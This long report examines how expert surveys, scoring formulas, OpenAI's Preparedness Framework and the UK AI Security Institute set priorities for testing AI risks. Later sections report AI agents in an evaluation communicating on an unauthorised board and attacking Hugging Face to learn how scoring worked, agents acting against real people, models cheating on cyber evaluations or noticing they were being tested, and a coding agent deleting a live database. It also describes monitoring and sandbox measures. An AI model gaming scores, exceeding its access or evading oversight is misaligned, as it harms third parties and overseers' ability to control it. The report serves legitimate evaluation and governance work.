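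With mitigations, the average severity of every risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell to 9%. The difference between 9% and 11% is too small to justify treating these risks differently.

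The reductions are not a reliable guide to where safeguards work best. The chance of catastrophe fell furthest for some of the risks that started highest, perhaps because experts consider them easier to reduce, or perhaps only because they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. They also deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing.

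### How far the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied a formal consensus rule to experts' ratings of how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for addressing it, both on five-point scales. They did not apply the rule to severity ratings. Experts reached consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median (the middle rating) and a majority were exactly on it. The threshold for this majority is over 60% in the methods section but over 50% in a supplement.

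Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable AI users are to a risk. If 65 choose 5, 27 choose 4 and 8 choose something lower, the ratings pass both versions of the rule. If 55 choose 5 and 37 choose 4, the ratings pass only the looser version.

The experts agreed most about who is extremely vulnerable. Ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for those with a median of 3, even though the consensus rule is harder to satisfy at the end of the scale. Only 4 and 5 count as close to a median of 5, while 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to a median of 3.

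On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities. An average hides this disagreement. The panel's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be the same whether every expert had answered 21.5% or half had answered 3% and the other half 40%. Someone setting a budget needs to know whether the panel is split, because a split is a reason to fund research that could show who is right.

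The experts' top concerns were widely scattered too. All 272 saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had chosen three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. The experts chose the top risk about twice as often as that, but nearly three quarters of them did not choose it. Even if the panel were a random sample of experts, each of these shares would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is enough to change their order.

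### How much weight the percentages can carry

Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel by emailing experts from their own database, asking them to suggest colleagues, approaching others through professional networks, and letting people nominate themselves on a public form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of the 826 people invited through the database or by colleagues, 163 took part, which suggests that about 40% of the panel came through professional networks or self-nomination. The panel was not a random sample, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers and to specialise in the risks that worry them.

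The panel for MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies. But 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe, while three people were from Latin America and the Caribbean and two were from Africa. Only nine said they worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

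Knowing a subject well does not make someone good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so their estimates are not directly comparable with the panel's. The researchers consider the panel's answers broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This standard is loose, since a 20% estimate would meet it even if the platforms' estimate were 2%.

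#### What counts as a catastrophe

A more basic problem with the headline result is that a harm can count as catastrophic without causing anything like a million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is enough, and several experts spread this over the five years and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold. One commented that financial scams using AI already exceed it. Another calculated that if a million programmers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the damage would be catastrophic on this scale, even if society as a whole gained from AI.

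The study therefore does not show that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks. Some of the probability they assigned is for ordinary losses that add up, and the published averages do not separate these from disasters. This problem had already appeared in pilots of the survey. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion, so the scale has no category for a loss of $50 billion.

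The severity levels are also inconsistent across areas of harm. Election interference counts as "minor", as does a financial loss of under $1 million. An authoritarian takeover counts only as "severe", as does a loss of $100 million. Two experts who expect the same events could therefore give different ratings if one is thinking mainly about democracy and the other mainly about money.

It is also unclear what the experts compared AI with. One mentioned a medical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. This expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only the additional deaths compared with the most likely alternative test. If some experts counted all the harm involving AI and others counted only the harm it adds, their averages mix two quantities.

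#### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both. The researchers warn against combining the probabilities into a single figure, according to MIT Sloan's 2026 press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*.

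The chances of catastrophe for the five most severe risks add up to 90%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe could be much lower. It would be 63% if the risks were independent, and could be as low as 21.5% if the same event lay behind all five. The panel did not estimate how the risks are connected, so its answers give no reason to prefer any of these figures.

The way the list divides risks also affects the ranking of concerns. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are separate entries, although both involve people being misled on a large scale. As a single entry, they could have received from 22% to 44%, depending on how many experts chose both, and might have come first. Before using such a ranking to divide a budget, an evaluator should check whether merging or splitting the closest categories changes the order.

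### Risks that fit the scale badly

AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems themselves could be harmed, did not fit the survey because none of the ten areas of harm covers AI systems as possible victims. Experts were instructed to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One expert thought that the risk almost certainly amounts to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might exceed that of all factory farming. Another was more worried that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. A single rating cannot represent both of these risks. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant.

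Overreliance may have a similar problem that is easier to miss. It ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give weight to risks outside their own field, or to concerns that the scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems likely, because the definition of overreliance given to the experts includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the ten areas covers either. One expert who rated its severity pointed to lawyers who used invented citations in court, which could cost $10,000 in a single case. Another feared a gradual loss of judgement in medicine, education and government that would be very hard to reverse. Unlike the lawyers' costs, this loss has no obvious place on the scale.

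A low severity score is therefore a weak reason to drop a risk from a priority list unless someone has checked that the scale could measure the harm.

### What an evaluator can use

Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether anyone could build a valid test for each risk, so feasibility needs a separate assessment. Not all of the top five risks are suitable targets for evaluation. Competitive dynamics, for example, means that companies and countries race to release AI systems and neglect safety. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Testing a model cannot measure this race or how far AI concentrates power in a few companies. The findings on these risks are more useful to competition authorities and legislators than to evaluators, much as the public's concern about governance was in 2023.

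The panel gave one rating to all dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattacks, AI research, awareness of the system's own situation, and the ability to spread copies of itself. These are natural targets for evaluation, but each needs different tests, and a single rating is too broad to show which to test first. An evaluator with the resources to test only three of the eight would have to ask the experts again about each capability separately.

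The vulnerability ratings are more useful for deciding where to test. The experts considered the information, finance and national security sectors most exposed overall. They gave health care a median vulnerability rating of 4 out of 5 for privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance. An evaluator studying overreliance could reasonably start with doctors who use AI for diagnosis.

The experts' written comments may be more useful to evaluators than their scores, because some describe how an AI system could cause harm. One expert recalled a report of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working on one step of a larger task, and imagined the same happening to air passenger records. An evaluator could test for this by giving an agent similar work on a copy of a database and recording whether it destroys data it wasn't told to touch. The comments still need checking.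 Another expert blamed Boeing plane crashes on AI, but if this refers to the two 737 MAX crashes, the software involved was a conventional flight-control system.

The ratings will also become outdated. In autumn 2025, one expert thought it conservative to forecast that AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours by 2030. A few months later, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on 16-hour tasks. That is far from reliable, but experts who had seen the result might have answered differently.

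### Where experts and the public seem to differ

The experts differed most clearly from the 2023 survey on overreliance, which featured in the public's top-ranked statement but came near the bottom of the experts' severity ranking. Overreliance ranked much higher on the experts' list of top concerns, which is a fairer comparison because the public also chose what mattered most and did not estimate harm on a scale. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the severity ranking.

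The two groups were closer on misuse, which the public ranked as the highest category of risk, while the experts were most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. The public also wanted oversight, and the experts similarly assigned primary responsibility for most risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The experts also judged that AI users and other affected people are the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks and have little power to reduce them. This strengthens the case for asking these people directly. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about who is vulnerable is mostly factual and could be settled by better evidence, while disagreement about who is responsible is mostly about values. Expertise in AI gives the panel a clear advantage only in judging who is vulnerable.

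Organisers could easily compare public and expert views by showing a representative sample of the public the same 24 risks, explaining each in plain language, and asking people to choose the three that concern them most. People would not need to estimate probabilities, and asking them before and after a short briefing would show how much any difference from the experts' views depends on information.

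## Scoring which evaluation work is feasible

Besides severity ratings like those Saeri and colleagues collected, an evaluator with a fixed budget needs to know how tractable each risk is, meaning how far extra effort would reduce it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of many research areas in AI reliability and security, then multiplied the two ratings to score each area. By their count, six of the ten highest-scoring areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This somewhat supports funding such evaluations, but the order within the list is much less reliable, because few people rated each area and a different formula would change the order.

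### Two questions and one formula

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to assess 105 research areas in 20 categories, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and could skip any area they did not know. They made 546 assessments, or about ten per person and five per area.

For each area, respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

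- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

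The highest possible score is 25. Cyber-capability evaluations averaged 4.50 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, so their score is 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13. These are the ten highest-scoring areas:

| Research area | Importance | People who rated importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 3 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 | 3 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
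| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 9 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Cyber-capability evaluations | 4.50 | 4 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 16 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | 4.43 | 7 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 7 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
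| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 4.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 18.06 |
| Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 | 4 | 4.00 | 18.00 |

A research area can be tractable in this sense even if an evaluation isn't feasible, because research can make measurable progress without producing a valid test. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden capabilities, more than rated any other area, and they largely agreed that $10 million would bring progress. This is compatible with the limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe, since better detection methods would find more hidden capabilities without ever proving that none remain. One respondent similarly expected researchers to find the capabilities they already suspect but to struggle with those nobody anticipates.

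The field is still far from having a dependable test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that its results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A high tractability rating is therefore a good reason to fund developing a test, but an evaluator should not yet count on being able to run one.

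### What multiplication does to the order

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the ratings because they think an area should do well on both to deserve priority. Multiplying makes sense for quantities like deaths and probabilities. If a project would prevent 1,000 deaths if it succeeded and has a 10% chance of success, it prevents 100 deaths on average, and doubling either number doubles the benefit. Agreement ratings don't work this way, because someone who chooses "agree" (4) has not expressed twice as much agreement as someone who chooses "disagree" (2).

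The formula also pushes a grave risk down the list if nobody can yet test for it. A risk rated 5 for importance and 1 for tractability scores 5, below the 9 given to a risk rated 3 on each.

The same expert answers can give one of the survey's security measures, access control and interface hardening, different ranks depending on how they are scored. It came joint third of 76 areas for importance, at 4.75, but its tractability was only 2.75. Multiplying the two ratings gives 13.06, which puts it 44th. Adding them instead would put it joint 36th. Multiplying them but numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would put it 48th.

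A third method is to set a minimum for feasibility and order whatever passes by importance. In this invented example, the minimum is 3.0:

| Evaluation | Importance | Feasibility | Product | Sum | Order with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims that an AI system hides | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 (third) | 7.5 (first) | Set aside |
| Help with biological weapons | 4.4 | 3.0 | 13.2 (second) | 7.4 (second) | First |
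| False answers to factual questions | 3.5 | 3.8 | 13.3 (first) | 7.3 (third) | Second |

Multiplying the ratings favours the easiest test, while adding them favours the gravest risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains that such ratings establish only an order, so there is no correct way to add or multiply them. Medical physicists have the same difficulty when they multiply ratings to find the riskiest steps in radiotherapy. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) adds that even averaging such ratings across people lacks a formal justification.

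The minimum seems the most useful of the three for an evaluator, provided that risks below it move to a list for research on new tests. However, an area that a handful of people rated 2.9 is hardly different from one they rated 3.0. Publishing both ratings beside any combined order would let readers see which areas narrowly missed the minimum.

O'Brien and colleagues say they also required a minimum average of 4 on both questions when selecting their 15 most promising areas. However, two of the 15 have lower tractability averages, 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly 15 areas in the full results meet the minimum, but two of them, communication between agents and alignment with a plurality of values, are missing from the published selection.

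#### A formula that counts effort and existing work

The promise score also ignores how many people already work on a problem. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, included this when they compared 68 possible projects for AI security:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 counts the new project, so if three organisations already work on a problem, a fourth is credited with a quarter of the value. Fourteen experts rated importance and seven others rated effort, so nobody could raise a favourite project's score on both measures.

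The results depend heavily on how Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings. They turned the ratings 1 to 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording the experts had seen. With 14 raters, changing one rating from 4 to 5 raises a project's average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The tenth most important project scored 35.20 and the first scored 46.89, so two such changes would move the tenth project to first place.

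Ranking projects by importance produced a very different list from ranking them by cost-effectiveness. A collection of security guidance and training materials was the most cost-effective project, with a score of 2.29, but scored only 8.75 on importance. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems scored highest on importance but 0.18 on cost-effectiveness. By the published scores, protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems were the only project in the top ten on both measures. Gekker and colleagues sensibly drew their final agenda from both lists.

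### How few people stand behind each score

Six of the top ten areas in the 2025 survey each had importance ratings from only three or four people. If one of the four people who rated cyber-capability evaluations had rated their importance one point lower, the area's score would have dropped to 18.06 and its rank from fifth to joint eighth. The same change by one of the three people who rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations would have moved that area from second to fifth. These small margins support O'Brien and colleagues' warning that readers should treat the results as directional.

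The researchers left 29 areas out of the ranking because at most two people had rated their importance or tractability. These include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. They also include evaluations of automated AI research and development, for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions in the six benchmarks they examined. A funder who reads only the ranking could mistake a shortage of raters for a low priority. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that were missing from the original list.

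People who work in a field may also rate it as important and tractable, partly because they know it well and partly because they would benefit from funding for it. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people whose publications they had selected as examples of each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether people favoured their own work. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more for both importance and tractability. The researchers regard this as a strong signal, but a survey of people promoting their own fields would produce the same result.

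Some evidence suggests that specialists don't uniformly overrate their own subject. Ten people rated the use of AI feedback to train AI systems, and their scores averaged only 3.10 for importance and 2.80 for tractability. Three people rated a branch of machine learning theory, with averages of 2.00 and 2.33. The ranking would still be distorted if evaluation researchers were more enthusiastic about their subject than theorists were about theirs, so a second group from neighbouring fields should rate the same areas.

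### Keeping feasibility apart from effectiveness

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks from the most capable AI models. Experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible", which kept judgements of feasibility separate from ratings of effectiveness.

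Between 62% and 87% of experts agreed, depending on the risk, that independent audits before a model's release would be effective. Between 70% and 86% said the same of risk assessments before release, which include tests for dangerous capabilities. At most 9% of experts called any one of the 27 measures infeasible, and Uuk and colleagues conclude that at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible.

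That conclusion is too strong. The survey had no separate scale for feasibility, so the researchers counted everyone who did not choose "Not feasible" as believing the measure was feasible. Some of those experts may have had no opinion or answered only the question about effectiveness. The instructions also told them to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen, which set aside most practical obstacles. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people are more likely to have tried to carry out such measures.

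The written comments on feasibility are more cautious, though only 24 experts made them and they may not represent the rest. Several doubted that anyone could forecast a model's specific risks before training it. Others noted that auditors lack standard evaluation methods and may miss biases or harms that develop slowly. These comments are more useful to an evaluator than the 91% figure because they identify obstacles. A better survey would have experts rate feasibility separately and name the obstacle whenever they give a low rating.

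### Why a test may be infeasible

A low tractability rating could mean either that nobody knows how to build a test or that the test would cost $30 million instead of $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues partly address this ambiguity by listing important areas with low tractability separately and recommending larger programmes for some of them.

Sometimes there is no agreed measure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers lack even a theoretical approach to measuring an AI system's propensities, the aims and drives that determine how it uses its abilities. Ordinary skills can be hard to measure too. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result therefore depended as much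 on the testers' method as on the model's ability. More staff would not solve this problem without research on measurement.

In other cases a valid test exists, but the evaluator has no access to the model. Outside researchers may need an unreleased system, a version without safety training, or permission to train it further. A developer can grant this access, and a regulator may be able to require it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest tax incentives and waived fees. Wider access is risky, however, because thieves could misuse a version without safeguards.

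Secrecy is a particular obstacle to testing for misuse. Evaluators must be at least as good as attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart think this is probably achievable when the attackers are amateurs, but doubt it when they are states. The capabilities of state attackers are classified, so an outside team cannot tell whether its test is demanding enough. Government evaluators with security clearance could set the standard, but the public would then have to trust a result it could not inspect.

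A test may also lack a human baseline, the performance of skilled people on the same tasks. Evaluators can often pay specialists to provide one. If a task takes a specialist 160 hours, three successful attempts take 480 paid hours, and 30 such tasks take 14,400. At $100 an hour, the baseline alone would cost $1.44 million. If no human can complete a task, evaluators cannot get a baseline at any price. They could still check whether the AI system's solution works, but they could not express the task's difficulty in human working time.

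Finally, some effects appear only after years of use. A study of whether doctors lose diagnostic skill by relying on AI might take five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The 2025 survey puts such work at a disadvantage because its questions are about progress within two years. Evaluators can look for early signs, such as doctors who stop checking the system's answers, and compare them with later changes in skill. To measure those changes, they would have to test the doctors before the system is introduced.

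## Lists chosen by experts alone: OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI and the UK's AISI, both large evaluators, choose what to test with advice from specialists and without a public consultation. OpenAI gives a risk top priority only if it can be measured. The company may study a risk that nobody can yet measure, but it does not commit to testing every new model for it.

An incident in July 2026 tested this approach. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's experts had already put that kind of behaviour on their list, but among the risks still under research, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved.

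### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Only capabilities whose risks meet five criteria become "Tracked Categories", which OpenAI measures before each major release.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it | What it checks |
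|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to a severe harm | Plausibility |
| Measurable | Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Part of feasibility |
| Severe | A plausible scenario leads to harm on the scale given above | Size of the harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | What AI adds |
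| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it | Time left to respond |

The "measurable" criterion covers the hardest part of feasibility, finding a valid test, but not how long the test would take to build, what it would cost, or whether anyone could run it safely. None of the five criteria can show whether the list is complete, because they apply only to risks that somebody has already proposed.

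"Net new" risks could include an existing kind of harm that AI makes much cheaper to carry out. Suppose a fraud scheme costs $1 million in wages when people run it and $10,000 in computing when an AI system does.

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, so even an extremely severe risk is left out if there is no test for it. Under O'Brien and colleagues' formula, a grave risk that is hard to work on loses points but stays in the ranking. OpenAI's rule avoids the false precision of such scores, but one doubtful judgement can keep a risk out.

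OpenAI tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before release. At "Critical", it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing the model.

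### Where judgement enters

Applying the criteria takes a lot of judgement. Self-improvement does not directly cause deaths or losses, but OpenAI tracks it because faster progress could outpace human oversight, with consequences that are hard to predict. The company calls this risk "potentially irremediable".

OpenAI treated persuasion more strictly. It had tracked persuasion since 2023 but took it off the list in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change at the time. OpenAI says that many of the dangers need society-wide solutions and do not fit the criteria. It mentions its definition of severe harm but does not say which criterion persuasion fails.

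In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion may meet even that requirement, because a country could not easily undo the result of a national election decided by an AI-run influence campaign.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the tracked group because it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, since much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret. The company still considers the risk very severe and promises to prioritize research on it.

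OpenAI made nuclear weapons one of five "Research Categories". These are capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously, or that do not directly cause harm but could weaken safeguards against other risks. For each one, the company promises to work out how harm could occur, develop better measurements and publish summaries where feasible.

Others have already built tests in several of these five areas. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of the institute's posts since February 2024, lists work related to four of them.

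| OpenAI's research category | What it covers | Related work by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Multi-step cyberattack simulations (2026) |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use | Comparison of ten detection methods (December 2025) |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources | RepliBench, a set of replication tests (spring 2025) |
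| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Tests of escape from closed environments (March 2026) and of sabotage of safety research (April 2026) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat | None listed |

These tests may still fall short of OpenAI's standard, which requires a close link between the score and the potential for severe harm. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. But the table suggests that a judgment of "not yet measurable" can become outdated within a year, so a list that uses this criterion needs a fixed date for rechecking it.

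OpenAI's staff make these judgements. They seek comments "where appropriate" from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of how harm could occur and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The public has no role, although OpenAI took part in the 2023 survey.

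Outsiders cannot be sure who does the daily work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

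Two of OpenAI's research categories fit this behaviour closely. "Long-range autonomy" covers a cyberattack that an AI system carries out without human direction, and "undermining safeguards" covers attempts to defeat the controls placed on the system. OpenAI had connected them with hacking in its entry on High cyber capability, where it warned that a model able to bypass sandboxing (confinement to a closed computing environment) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

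The list therefore did well on completeness and plausibility, at least for this risk. The failure was in deciding which precautions to take. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that monitoring focused on the runs the company considered most dangerous and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

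Tracking long-range autonomy might have helped, because OpenAI would have had to measure it and might have understood the model's abilities better. But the company already tracked cyber capability and was still unprepared. Its framework also ties most duties to a model's release.

Once a model reaches High cyber capability, the 2025 text does call for safeguards against misalignment (the model having aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. It is not entirely clear that this requirement applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, says only that it "probably" does, and an evaluation is not obviously a form of internal use. Moving an item from one part of the list to the other would not, on its own, have led to monitoring of the agents.

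### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another reason for the rewrite was that the company's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. Earlier that month, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different unreleased model.

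The immediate changes were to safeguards. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

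The August announcement of the rewrite contained no new list of categories and did not change the place of long-range autonomy or the undermining of safeguards in the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level under the existing framework.

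OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond the list. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their closed environment or contact agents outside it. These attempts amount to a continuous test for one part of undermining safeguards, whatever category that risk belongs to.

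Other evaluators could avoid the same gap by adding a column to their lists for the precautions that apply during testing. These precautions should be strictest for capabilities that nobody can yet measure well, because evaluators are most likely to underestimate those.

### How the UK institute's priorities have changed

AISI spends public money, so it has more reason than a company to consult the public, but specialists set its priorities too. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government created in 2023 with an advisory board drawn mainly from AI research and national security. By May 2024 it was testing leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and checking how well their safeguards worked. In its first year, it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available.

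On 14 February 2025 AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It had some reason to leave bias to others, since the public benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined cover bias far more heavily than offensive cyber capabilities. But an institute with access to unreleased models could have helped fill the gaps that Weidinger and colleagues found in bias testing.

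That May the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a research agenda and named the partners that had given it insight into threats. These partners include leading AI companies, academics, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the defence and national security communities. AISI describes the agenda as a snapshot and says its programme has changed with AI capabilities and with government and international priorities.

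AISI continued to research social effects after its remit narrowed. Its index labels five posts "Human Influence", and AISI published four of them after the change of name. They cover persuasion, chatbots as a source of information for voters, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The number of posts does not show how AISI divides its budget, but AISI evidently considers persuasion worth measuring, even after OpenAI dropped it from its own framework.

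By October 2026, AISI's concern had shifted towards the period before a model's release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most advanced systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) also places the gaps in training and evaluation cycles. AISI wants developers to adopt new technical practices and controls, which could later become formal standards, but it is not asking for the power to impose them.

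AISI had run into one of these gaps itself. For a cyber evaluation, it gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

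The pause shows that feasibility also depends on safety. AISI had the staff, the money and a working test, but it could not run the test safely. An evaluator that puts dangerous capabilities first should budget for a secure environment before it promises results.

### Speed, secrecy and independence

A small group of experts can react quickly. OpenAI published its warning about Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By comparison, the 2023 survey took about four months from the vote to publication, and the MIT panel took three months to complete its rounds.

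An evaluator can respond quickly to a test result without choosing its whole list in a hurry. Sixteen months passed between OpenAI's 2025 framework and the announcement of a rewrite, long enough for several consultations of the 2023 survey's length. Evaluators could consult once a year and let their own experts add urgent risks in between.

A better argument for leaving some decisions to experts is that the public cannot see classified information about attackers or the details of a biological weapons test. The AI Security Institute, for example, runs exercises with national security partners.

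The reasons for including or excluding a risk are usually less sensitive than the test itself. OpenAI explained its decision on nuclear weapons in one paragraph, which contains nothing useful to a weapon maker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts review AI companies' confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The proposal is meant mainly for checking safeguards, but when an evaluator's reason for leaving out a risk must stay secret, these experts could also confirm that it is sound.

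Independence from companies is an argument for AISI but not for OpenAI, which assesses its own products. AISI is also better funded than its US counterpart, with an annual budget of about £66 million compared with $10 million, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*.

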